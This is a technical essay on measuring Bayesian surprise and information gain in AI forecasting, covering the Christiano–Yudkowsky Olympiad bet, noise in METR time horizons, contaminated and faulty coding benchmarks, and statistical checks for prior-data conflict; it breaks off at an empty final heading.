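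It happened at the last opportunity, in July 2025. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's model solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit, and that the Olympiad's coordinators gave it 35 points out of 42. OpenAI also announced a gold-level result, and according to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, its model worked under the contestants' rules, without tools or the internet. A prediction market on the bet resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

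The surprisal was 3.64 bits for Christiano and 2.64 for Yudkowsky. The difference is 1 bit, because gold was twice as probable under Yudkowsky's forecast.

Christiano had written that gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to "40% or something like that". (Transformative AI is usually taken to mean AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.) The KL divergence is:

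0.40 × log₂(0.40/0.25) + 0.60 × log₂(0.60/0.75) = 0.27 − 0.19 = 0.08 bits

The remainder is 3.57 bits, about 98% of the surprisal.

These figures are enough to recover the likelihoods that Christiano didn't state. Imagine 1,000 situations like his in 2022. Transformative AI arrives by 2040 in 250 of them, and an AI wins gold in 80. After a gold, 40% of the remaining situations have transformative AI by 2040, which is 32 of the 80:

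| | Gold by 2025 | No gold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 32 | 218 | 250 |
| No transformative AI by 2040 | 48 | 702 | 750 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The likelihood of gold was therefore 32/250 (12.8%) if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and 48/750 (6.4%) if it wasn't. Averaging the two surprisals gives the remainder again: 0.40 × 2.97 + 0.60 × 3.97 = 3.57 bits. Without a gold, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 should have fallen to 218/920 (23.7%), an update of less than a thousandth of a bit.

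The update he could expect from the Olympiad in 2022 was 0.007 bits. That is less than a hundredth of the 0.81 bits, the entropy of a 25% belief, that completely settling the question of transformative AI would have given him. Christiano seems to have understood this, since he called such updates "slow going" and wished the two men had a larger portfolio of bets.

He also said that gold might raise his probability of a *hard takeoff*, a sudden jump to very powerful AI, from 30% to 50%. The same calculation gives an update of 0.13 bits. It also gives gold a likelihood of 13.3% with a hard takeoff and 5.7% without one, and puts his probability of a hard takeoff at 28.3% if nobody had won gold. His total update isn't the sum of 0.13 and 0.08 bits, because the two questions are related. By the rule about merging, his update on the full list of four hypotheses, one for each combination of answers,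 was at least 0.13 bits and at most 3.64.

### Gold without the hardest problem

Christiano said his update would be in the same direction but somewhat smaller if an AI won gold in only some of the four years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. That condition applies to what actually happened. He had separately given a 4% probability to an AI solving the hardest problem, which he defined as problem 6, or as problem 3 if that was in combinatorics and problem 6 was in algebra.

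This exception applied in 2024, when AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind system, solved problem 6 but not problem 3. In 2025 the rule picked problem 6, and no AI solved it. So the 4% event didn't happen, and the gold came in one year only.

"Gold, but never the hardest problem" describes the outcome in more detail than "gold". Christiano's two forecasts imply that this more detailed outcome had a probability of 4% to 8%, which is a surprisal of 3.6 to 4.6 bits. The added detail could only increase his surprisal, but it reduced his update. If this kind of gold moved him to 35% instead of 40%, for example, the update would be 0.04 bits.

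### Why the update was so small

In 2022, gold was improbable for Christiano whether he assumed that transformative AI would arrive by 2040 or that it would not. Even if he had been sure that it would, gold would have had a surprisal of 2.97 bits. An ordinary sequence of coin tosses is a more extreme case because it is about equally improbable under every hypothesis that anyone takes seriously.

His reasons for the 8% help explain why the two likelihoods were so close. In the discussion under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano said that the hardest Olympiad problems seemed very hard for machines, but that some problems were easy for them and a gold sometimes takes only four solutions. With four years to try, an AI had a fair chance of meeting an unusually easy set, and he thought this possibility accounted for most of the probability of gold. A commenter who had been on the jury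 of a similar contest gave the 2015 Olympiad as an example. Five of its six problems were of kinds that a specialised program might solve, and solving those five would have earned 35 points. If an AI's chance of gold depends mostly on getting a lucky set of problems, a gold is weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, because the luck acts like measurement noise.

The 2025 Olympiad problems were unusual. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The models solved five problems rated from 5 to 25 and failed the sixth, which was rated 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the American national olympiad, so the five solutions showed better reliability but no new ability. The sixth problem was so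 hard that failing it ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

One of Epoch AI's own forecasts, published shortly before the contest, is an even clearer case of high surprisal with a small update. Epoch AI gave a 5% chance that a language model would either find a creative solution or solve problem 3 or problem 6, which are usually the two hardest. Language models then solved problem 3. Read literally, the 5% event happened, with a surprisal of 4.3 bits. But problem 3 had a rating of only 25 that year, and Epoch AI describes it as solvable by the obvious approach, so most of the surprise was about the problem's difficulty rather than the models' ability.

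The 3.64 bits also cover three and a half years of news. By the eve of the 2025 contest, Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released its results, and at that probability a gold has a surprisal of only half a bit. Christiano had already seen much of the evidence a gold would provide, for instance when Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points in 2024, enough for silver. Someone who had kept up with the field should have changed his mind little in July 2025, even if his estimate had risen from 25% to 40% in total since 2022.

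Transformative AI is also only loosely tied to mathematics contests. Christiano described the bet as mostly a test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and he didn't think it had much bearing on deep facts about intelligence. He also didn't think it would test whether trends can be extrapolated, since theorem proving had hardly any trend, or whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had invested in theorem proving.

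When two questions are only loosely related like this, a large update on one can lead to almost no update on the other. Suppose, for illustration, that Christiano had thought in 2022 that AI had a 10% chance of soon becoming good at difficult reasoning, and that gold had a 62% chance if it did and a 2% chance if it didn't. His overall probability of gold would be 8%, as before. A gold would raise his probability of the reasoning hypothesis from 10% to 77.5%, an update of 1.84 bits. If he also gave transformative AI by 2040 a 45% chance if the reasoning hypothesis was true and a 22.8% chance if it wasn't, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to 40%, as he said. The update on that question is still 0.08 bits.

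An update can also be small because the prior is concentrated on one hypothesis. The forecaster's colleague, who began at 99.9% for fast progress, had a surprisal of 5.3 bits when the model failed, more than the forecaster's 4.06. Her update was only 0.014 bits, although she used the same likelihoods. Similarly, someone who gave transformative AI by 2040 a 1% chance and agreed with Christiano's likelihood ratio of 2 would have moved to 2%, an update of 0.005 bits.

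With a likelihood ratio of 2, the update on a yes/no question can't exceed 0.086 bits whatever the prior is, so a different prior would have barely raised Christiano's update of 0.08 bits. He could have learned much more about 2040 from gold only if the likelihoods had been further apart. In the extreme case, gold would have been impossible without transformative AI by 2040 and 32% likely with it. His probability would then have gone from 25% to 100%, an update of 2 bits, and the remainder would still have been 1.64 bits.

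Christiano also saw a gold medal as a sign that his error bars might be too narrow, but this concerns how he makes forecasts, not when transformative AI will arrive.

### Two to one, or 1.05 to one

Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky would earn "1 bit of epistemic credit" from the bet if an AI won gold. The original post added that anyone who had given the two men equal weight should then give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight. If no AI won gold, they should give Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight, because Christiano had assigned that outcome a probability of 92% and Yudkowsky had assigned it 84%.

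A commenter thought this far too strong, because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question, and proposed ratios of about 1.05 and 1.005 instead. The commenter would also have updated more if the gold had come in 2022 than in 2025. Starting from equal weights, a ratio of 2 raises the probability that Yudkowsky is the better guide from 50% to 66.7%, an update of 0.08 bits. A ratio of 1.05 raises it to 51.2%, an update of 0.0004 bits, which is about 190 times smaller.

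Christiano replied that his numbers follow from treating each man as one expert in a mixture, or from having the two bet their credibility on a prediction market by the *Kelly rule*, which maximises the expected logarithm of a bettor's wealth. If each starts with 1,000 points, the market price of gold settles at 12%, halfway between their forecasts. After a gold, Yudkowsky has 1,000 × 16/12, or 1,333 points, and Christiano has 667. Without a gold, they have 955 and 1,045.

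But he also gave reasons for moving less. The other evidence about the two men is not independent of this result. The bet compared a few hours' thought by each of them, whereas observers want to know whose overall model of AI is right. Neither had a particularly careful view of the question. Christiano basically agreed that the 2-to-1 rule was unreasonable as advice, and moved it to a footnote. There he still calls it a natural method and endorses it in general, but says it would be reasonable not to update much in either direction.

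The data processing inequality supports that retreat. A ratio of 2 is correct if the only hypotheses are that the probability of gold was 8% and that it was 16%. Whose model of AI is better is a different question, and the result bears on it only as far as the two numbers came from the models. Suppose there is some chance w that they did, and that otherwise both models would have implied the same 12%. The likelihood ratio after a gold is then:

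(12 + 4w) / (12 − 4w)

The ratio is 2 if w is 1, and 1.4 if w is one half. The commenter's 1.05 requires a w of about 7%, which also gives a ratio of 1.007 for no gold, close to the commenter's 1.005. The two ratios are therefore consistent, but they imply that the forecasts had almost nothing to do with how either man thinks about AI. A w of 7% seems too low for Christiano, who looked up past problems and medal thresholds before settling on 8%. It is more plausible for Yudkowsky, who said he would have to look into the question before naming a more exact figure.

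## Noisy and doubtful results

Benchmark scores and Olympiad medals depend partly on luck. A model can beat its forecast because it is better than expected or because the measurement is wrong, and the forecaster has to decide how much of her surprise to attribute to each explanation.

### The gain

Suppose that before a release the forecaster's belief about the model's true capability is a normal curve with centre m and standard deviation τ. "True capability" here means the average score that the model would get over many equally good versions of the test. The published score is this capability plus an independent measurement error, which is also normal, with centre 0 and standard deviation s. Her forecast for the score is then a normal curve centred on m, with variance

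σ² = τ² + s²

The *gain*, K, is the share of that variance that comes from uncertainty about capability:

K = τ² / (τ² + s²)

K is about 0.01 if the noise is ten times as large as her uncertainty about capability, 0.5 if they are equal, and 0.9 if the noise is a third as large. K can also be low because she already knows the model's capability well, perhaps from a preview, which makes τ small.

To update on a score x, she multiplies the prior density of each capability θ by the likelihood of x. The product is proportional to

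exp[−(θ − m)²/2τ² − (x − θ)²/2s²]

Collecting the terms in θ turns this into another normal curve, with centre m + K(x − m) and variance (1 − K)τ². Her estimate therefore moves a fraction K of the way from the forecast to the score. Since the score is zσ from the centre, her estimate moves by Kzσ. Her prior standard deviation, τ, equals σ√K, so in units of that standard deviation:

shift in belief = z√K

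The KL divergence between two normal curves depends only on this shift and on the ratio of their variances, which is 1 − K here. In nats:

Bayesian surprise = ½[shift² + (1 − K) − 1 − ln(1 − K)] = ½[K(z² − 1) − ln(1 − K)]

The table converts the results to bits:

| Gain (K) | Shift in belief at z = 3 (prior standard deviations) | Bayesian surprise at z = 3 | Bayesian surprise at z = 0 | Average expected before the release |
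|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.065 | 0.00004 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

A z-score of 3 is equally improbable in every row. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 10 points and the company reports whole points, a 30-point miss has a surprisal of 11.1 bits regardless of the gain. The remainder is nearly all of that when the gain is 0.01, but 4.3 bits when the gain is 0.9.

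A score exactly at the centre of the forecast still produces an update, because it makes the forecaster surer of what she already thought. With a gain of 0.9, her standard deviation shrinks to about a third of its former size, which is an update of 1.0 bit. With a gain of 0.1, even a result three standard deviations from the centre produces a smaller update. At that gain, a result would need a z-score of 3.7 to produce 1.0 bit.

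### How noisy time horizons are

METR publishes an interval with each time horizon, so the noise in the measure is unusually easy to estimate. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval is 3.5 doublings wide, and a 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 0.89 doublings. Earlier models typically had intervals of about a factor of two in each direction, which gives a standard deviation of 0.51 doublings.

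The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. That interval corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.95 doublings. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Suppose a forecaster had expected Opus 4.6 to have a true time horizon of 6 hours, with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings (an 80% interval of roughly 4 to 9 hours). The measured figure was twice her estimate. With noise of 0.95 doublings, the gain is 0.22, so she should raise her estimate only to 7 hours, an update of 0.16 bits. If METR could measure time horizons to within 0.1 doublings, the same 12 hours would take her to 11.7 hours, an update of 4.3 bits. (The published interval is longer on the upper side, so a symmetrical error is only an approximation.)

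More attempts at the same tasks wouldn't remove most of this noise. METR runs each task six times, but a model's six results on a task tend to be alike. A GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on another third. Its measured time horizon therefore depends heavily on which tasks METR included. In a March review of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) called the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty. METR uses only about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours.

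Other errors come from the analysis, and they can be large for models near the limit of the task set:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent 50% time horizons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a mistake in the fitting method | Down by up to 20% | METR |
| Fitting other reasonable curves | Down by up to 35% | METR |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | Opus 4.6 down by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes; most others within 5–10% | METR |
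| Correcting for noise in the task lengths | Down by perhaps 30%, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible | METR |
| Counting people's failed attempts at the tasks | Up by 28–47% | ErnestScribbler |

METR expects noise in the task lengths to inflate the highest time horizons, for the same reason that a forecaster should move only part of the way towards a noisy score. If a researcher's guess puts a task among the longest in the set, the guess is probably too high. METR estimates that 80% of such guesses are within a factor of four of the true length. But the effect in the last row of the table lowers time horizons, so it isn't clear whether the published figures are too high or too low overall.

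The curve-fitting can also lower a model's time horizon when its results improve. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's occasional failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on short tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently, and without them it dropped more steeply on long tasks.

Errors that affect every model in the same way matter less to a forecaster who starts from METR's previous figures. If all the tasks are 30% shorter than METR believes, the old record and the new one are both too high by the same factor, and the growth between them is still correct. METR says that the error bars for comparisons between models are somewhat smaller than those for single models, though still too wide for a 10% or 20% lead to be meaningful. This helps to explain how Cotra could forecast the record for the end of 2026 with a standard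 deviation of only 0.84 doublings, less than the noise in the figure for Opus 4.6 alone. Her forecast was too narrow unless much of the error carries over from one measurement to the next.

### Capability at what?

The gain also depends on which capability the forecaster wants to know about. SWE-bench Verified checks whether a model's code change passes automated tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, to review 296 changes written by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points higher on the automated tests than in the maintainers' reviews.

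The maintainers' judgments were noisy too. METR mixed in 47 unlabeled changes that people had written and the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these human-written changes, so METR adjusted the models' approval rates by dividing them by 68%. It doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because each had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after feedback.

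A known gap of 24 points wouldn't reduce the gain, since the forecaster could subtract it. But she doesn't know the gap for the next model. METR's data suggest that the gap was growing by about 10 points a year, but the standard error is 5.5 points. If only the best model at each date counts, the estimate falls to about 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12. This uncertainty adds noise for anyone who wants to know how useful AI is to programmers. The same score can therefore have a high gain for "AI can pass these tests" and a much lower one for "AI can write code that projects will accept".

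### Contaminated tests and faulty grading

Some errors are larger than a normal curve with a small standard deviation allows for. A model may have seen the answers in training, a grading program may reject correct work, or a company may publish only its best result. If a company ran a test ten times and reported only the highest score, that score would be too high by 1.5 standard deviations on average, and nobody outside the company could tell.

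OpenAI found the first two problems in a benchmark it had helped to create. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, usually tests that required details missing from the instructions. One test, for instance, required a function with a particular name, so correct solutions that used another name failed.

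Those 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had expected, and the audit didn't cover 362 of the benchmark's tasks. If the faulty tasks are impossible to solve honestly, a model can honestly score at most 83.6%, so it could have reached the median forecast of 88% for 2025 only by passing tasks it should have failed. The actual score of 80.9% was below the forecast, but that is poor evidence that coding ability was lower than forecasters expected.

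GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them relied on knowledge of a later version of the software. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training, and it stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI has a commercial interest in which benchmarks people trust, but this evidence counted against its own model as well as its competitors'.

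OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too, and retracted the recommendation. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some broken ones, which make up at least 10 points of its score. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete solution can pass.

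A score with these faults can mislead, but it usually still carries some information. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 47 models on four older benchmarks and found that contamination raised most models' scores by similar amounts. A forecaster could therefore mostly ignore contamination when predicting which model is best, but not when predicting the score itself. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) reports a less reassuring experiment, which deleted, rewrote or garbled parts of the test problems. These changes shouldn't make a model do consistently better, but several models improved, by differing amounts, perhaps because the altered problems still triggered memories of the originals. The same score from two models may therefore warrant different information gains.

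### A score that may be unrelated to capability

The following example shows how the possibility of a complete failure affects an update. Capability is measured from the centre of the forecast in prior standard deviations, so the prior is a normal curve with centre 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, which makes the gain 0.8. There is also a 5% chance that the score is invalid, meaning that it is unrelated to capability and comes from a normal curve with centre 0 and standard deviation 10.

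Suppose the score is 4. The probability density at 4 is 0.00059 for a valid score and 0.037 for an invalid one, which is 62 times higher. The prior odds that the score is valid are 19 to 1, and dividing them by 62 gives odds of 0.31, or a probability of 23%. The best estimate of capability is 0.8 × 4, or 3.2, if the score is valid, and stays at 0 if it isn't. The average of the two estimates, weighted by probability, is 0.23 × 3.2, or about 0.75.

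| Score | Estimate if the score can't be invalid | Probability that the score is valid | Estimate of capability | Surprisal above that of a score of 0 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 97% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 83% | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 23% | 0.75 | 7.1 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 0.01% | 0.0005 | 7.7 |

The capability estimate rises up to a score of about 3, then falls back towards the prior. A model that scores 6 gets a lower estimate than one that scores 2. Surprisal keeps rising with the score, but the Bayesian surprise about capability falls from more than 2 bits at a score of 2 to 1.1 bits at 4 and almost nothing at 6.

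The forecaster does learn from a score of 6, but only about the test. Her probability that the score is invalid rises from 5% to 99.99%, an update of 4.3 bits. So a very surprising result can leave her view of AI unchanged, even though the test normally has a high gain.

### Fat tails and conflict

Philip Dawid worked out conditions for this behaviour in 1973, and Anthony O'Hagan developed the theory of outlier rejection further in 1979. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of such results. If the prior and the noise are both normal, the posterior is centred on a compromise between the prior and the data, however badly they conflict. In the example, a score of 6 would give an estimate of 4.8, which would require a capability 4.8 standard deviations above the prior's centre and an error of 2.4 noise standard deviations. O'Hagan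 and Pericchi consider a compromise unrealistic when it conflicts with both sources of information.

A forecaster can reject an extreme score completely only if the noise has fatter tails than the prior. Either an extreme capability or a large error could produce such a score, and the tails determine which is more likely. Under the normal prior, a capability of 6 has about one 66-millionth of the density of a capability of 0. If the noise followed a t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.5, an error of 6 would have one 2,400th of the density of an error of 0. The more extreme the score, the more likely a large error becomes relative to an extreme capability.

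If the noise is normal and the prior has fatter tails, the forecaster discards the prior and believes the score. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi recommend fat-tailed priors for clinical trials for this reason. Past data may give a good idea of roughly where a treatment's effect lies but very little information about the tails. They write that light-tailed priors "may be called 'dogmatic'" because the data can't override them. If the prior and the noise have equally fat tails, the posterior can have two peaks, one near the forecast and one near the score, and the forecaster needs more evidence to choose between them.

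Whether to believe an astonishing AI result therefore depends on whether breakthroughs or faulty tests are more common. Suppose the forecaster in the example also allows a 1% chance of a breakthrough, in which case capability follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. A score of 6 now raises her probability of a breakthrough from 1% to only 17%, because a fault, at 5%, was five times as likely to begin with.

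The same reasoning applies to trends. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) covers fitting a line through many observations. Assuming heavy-tailed errors keeps a few outliers from pulling the line towards them. Someone who extrapolates benchmark scores could use such a model to limit the effect of one contaminated result.

### "The benchmark is flawed"

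One objection is that this gives forecasters an excuse to dismiss any surprising result, because every benchmark has flaws. If a forecaster raises her probability of a fault from 5% to 50% only because she dislikes a score, the score will change her mind less than it should.

A forecaster can avoid this by setting the probability of an invalid score before the release. In the example, someone who wants to be 90% sure that a score of 4 is invalid needs a prior probability of about 13%. To be equally sure that a score of 3 is invalid, she needs a prior of 70%, and someone who believed that would have had little reason to consult the test. A probability fixed in advance also applies to scores she likes. If she looks for contamination only after high scores and for broken tests only after low ones, she violates conservation of expected evidence.

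The probability that a result is invalid depends on the kind of outcome. It is higher for a public benchmark whose answers are on the internet than for a private one, and very low for a computer-checked proof. Publishing an estimate allows others to test it. Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of SWE-bench Verified tasks were faulty, and an audit showed that this was too low, although the estimate covered faulty tasks rather than invalid scores.

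The AI Futures Project faced a harder case when it graded *AI 2027*, the scenario it had published in April 2025. It judged that progress on the measures it could check had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In replies to readers, it said that one grade was arguably too harsh. It had overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025, because METR had not yet published a study finding that AI slowed some of them down. That high starting estimate made later progress look smaller than it was. This explanation calls for caution because it came after the result and favoured the forecasters. But readers can check it against METR's study, and the AI Futures Project described the mistake as its own.

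Replication is a stronger check than argument. Suppose the forecaster who saw a score of 4 finds a second test with the same noise and an independent 5% chance of being invalid. If the model scores 4 again, the probability that the first score was valid rises from 23% to 97%, and her estimate of capability rises from 0.75 to 3.5. If the model scores 0.5 on the second test, the probability falls to 0.2% and her estimate falls to 0.4.

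Replication also shows when a prior is too rigid. After two independent scores of 6, a forecaster with the plain normal prior still gives only a 0.8% chance that the first score was valid, because she considers it more likely that both tests failed and happened to agree. If her prior had allowed a 1% chance of a breakthrough, the second 6 would have raised the probability of a breakthrough from 17% to 98%.

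This works only if the second test can succeed where the first fails. Two benchmarks built from the same public code can both leak into training, and their agreement then adds very little. METR's comparison of public and private tasks was a better check. Excluding the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, and contamination was an obvious possible cause. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks about making programs run better. The model was also strong on other tasks of that type, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR therefore suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can move a time horizon. This is a reason to assume a lower gain, but not to discard the result.

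## When surprise shows that the forecasting model was wrong

Updating by Bayes' theorem shifts probability among the hypotheses on a forecaster's list, but it can't add a new one. If the true explanation isn't on the list, she can update correctly on a very surprising result, hardly change her mind, and still be badly wrong. This is the best argument against the small updates in the earlier examples.

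The remainder, the part of the surprisal that isn't an update, limits how much better a missing hypothesis could have done. A hypothesis can at most make the outcome certain, so an unlisted one could have beaten the forecaster's by no more than the remainder. For Christiano's forecast of an Olympiad gold, that was 3.57 bits, a factor of about 12. A large remainder doesn't prove that a hypothesis is missing, since 20 tosses of a fair coin always leave a remainder of about 20 bits.

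### Neglected hypotheses

The physicist E. T. Jaynes explained in *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003) how extreme data can revive a hypothesis that nobody took seriously. An inspector has a box of widgets from one of eleven machines. Ten of the machines make one defective widget in six, and the other makes one in three. The inspector also gives a one-in-a-million chance that the machine has broken down and makes 99% of its widgets defective. If every widget he tests is defective, his probabilities change like this:

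| Defective widgets in a row | One in six defective | One in three defective | Broken machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 23.8% | 76.0% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 62.6% | 36.8% |
| 15 | 0.0002% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

For the first few widgets, he can ignore the broken machine without much harm. But if he never considers it, 15 defective widgets will make him 99.97% sure that the box came from the one-in-three machine, even though the data had a probability of only 1 in 14 million under that hypothesis.

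Jaynes applied the same reasoning to a telepathy experiment in which a Mrs Stewart guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly, when chance would give about 7,420. A result that extreme must make some previously neglected hypothesis plausible. But trickery or bad record-keeping would explain it as well as telepathy does, and Jaynes thought both were much more likely to begin with. The data raise the odds of all three by similar factors, so telepathy remains less likely than either of the others.

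A forecaster can prepare for this by reserving some probability for "something I haven't thought of", but it is hard to decide how probable this hypothesis makes each outcome. Suppose the forecaster whose other hypotheses gave her benchmark failure a 6% chance had reserved 5% for this one and assumed that it made a failure 50% likely. After the failure, its probability would rise to about 30%. She would then have good reason to trust her other hypotheses less, but she would need a specific new hypothesis to know whether to expect faster or slower progress.

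### Moving the centre or widening the forecast

Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal would suggest his error bars were too narrow. Correcting that means widening them, which is different from expecting faster progress. If a benchmark forecast is centred on 60 with a standard deviation of 10, the 80% interval runs from 47 to 73. Moving the centre up by 10 points gives an interval of 57 to 83. Doubling the standard deviation instead gives 34 to 86, which makes both very low and very high scores more probable.

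Widening a forecast can still change the probability of an event by a given date. Suppose Christiano's forecast for the arrival of transformative AI was a bell curve with 25% of its probability before 2040. Making the curve 1.5 times as wide, with the same median, would raise the 25% to 33%. It would also lower a 75% chance by some later date to 67%, because widening moves such probabilities towards 50%.

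A single miss seldom shows which correction is right. Several misses can, because their directions matter. Imagine two forecasters who each missed four independent results by 2, 1.5, 2.5 and 1 standard deviations. One forecaster was too low every time, and the other was alternately too low and too high. Compared with the hypothesis that the forecasts were fine, the evidence for each fault is:

| Fault | All four forecasts too low | Alternately too low and too high |
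|---|---|---|
| Centres 1.5 standard deviations too low | +8.7 bits | −2.2 bits |
| Standard deviations half what they should be | +3.3 bits | +3.3 bits |

The first forecaster should mainly move her forecasts up, and the second should widen hers.

### Comparing a surprise with what the model predicted

Statisticians have formal checks for whether a result is too surprising for the model that predicted it. Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, trace one common version to George Box's work of 1980. It is called a *prior predictive check*, and it has three steps:

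1. Average over all the hypotheses to get the forecast distribution.
2. Choose a measure of how odd an outcome is.
3. Calculate the probability that an outcome from the forecast distribution would be at least as odd as the actual one.

Surprisal is one possible measure of oddness. With this measure, the benchmark failure has a P value of 6%, and any sequence of 20 fair coin tosses has a P value of 100%, because every sequence has the same surprisal. The check also works for the two-peaked forecast, where a score of 65%, midway between the peaks, has a z-score of 0 but a P value of less than one in a million.

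A low P value doesn't show which part of the model is wrong. Nott and colleagues distinguish a wrong likelihood, under which no value of the unknown quantity fits the data well, from a *prior-data conflict*, in which some value fits but the prior made it very improbable. To check for a prior-data conflict, they measure the size of the update by the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. The forecaster calculates this divergence for the actual outcome and for every other possible outcome. The P value for this check is the probability of a divergence at least as large as the actual one.

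This check compares an update with its expected size, so even a tiny update can be suspicious. In the normal model of noisy scores, a result three standard deviations from the forecast produces an update of 0.065 bits if the gain is 0.01. But the expected update was 0.007 bits, and the chance of one at least this large (the P value) was 0.27%. The P value is the same at a gain of 0.9, where the update is 6.9 bits. Nott and colleagues caution that these P values don't measure evidence and are better used to calibrate the size of an update.

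The check fails if the outcome has no effect on beliefs. If a forecaster thought a benchmark failure was 6% likely under both fast and slow progress, her update is zero whatever happens, so her P value is always 100%. The check would not detect an error even if both of her likelihoods were wrong.

For this reason, Nott, Seah and colleagues (2019), in *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking*, advise checking the likelihood first. That usually takes more than one measurement. Suppose a forecaster expects a model's true capability to be 60, with a standard deviation of 6, and believes that each test score has noise with a standard deviation of 8. The model takes four tests and averages 80. If the scores are 78, 82, 79 and 81, they agree more closely than her noise figure implies. An average at least 20 points from her forecast had only a 0.6% chance, so her prior is more likely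 to be wrong. If the scores are 64, 96, 66 and 94, the average is the same, but under her noise figure, scores at least this scattered had only a 0.3% chance, whatever the model's capability. Her noise figure is then probably wrong, and she should correct it before drawing conclusions about capability.

### The cosmologists' surprise

Seehars, Amara and colleagues (2014), in *Information Gains from Cosmic Microwave Background Experiments*, developed a similar comparison to find out whether telescopes disagree. They define surprise as the observed KL divergence minus the expected one:

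S = D(posterior‖prior) − expected D

A positive value means that beliefs moved further than expected, and a negative value means that they moved less. In the normal model, the expected update is −½ ln(1 − K) nats. Subtracting it from the observed update gives:

S = K × (z² − 1)/2

The second factor is the amount by which the surprisal exceeded the forecast's entropy, so the gain, K, is the share of this excess surprisal that becomes an excess update. At a z-score of 3, the excess surprisal is 5.8 bits, so S is 5.2 bits with a gain of 0.9 and 0.06 bits with a gain of 0.01.

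*Quantifying Concordance in Cosmology* (Seehars, Grandis and colleagues, 2015) applied the measure to the nine-year results from NASA's WMAP satellite and the first cosmological results from the European Space Agency's Planck satellite, released in 2013. Both teams had mapped the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and estimated the settings of the same standard model of the universe. Going from WMAP's estimates to Planck's gave a surprise of 17.6 bits, which implied with 99.8% confidence that the two were inconsistent. A surprisal of 17.6 bits would be much stronger evidence, because it would mean odds of about 200,000 to 1. Most of the surprise came from a shift related to the amplitude of the radiation's fluctuations.

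When Planck published new results in 2015, its estimates had shifted from its earlier ones with a surprise of 56.3 bits, mostly along the same direction. The surprise between WMAP and Planck fell to −5.1 bits, so the two now agreed slightly better than expected. The check had correctly found a conflict, but resolving it didn't require adding new physics to the standard model of the universe.

### Changing the model after the result

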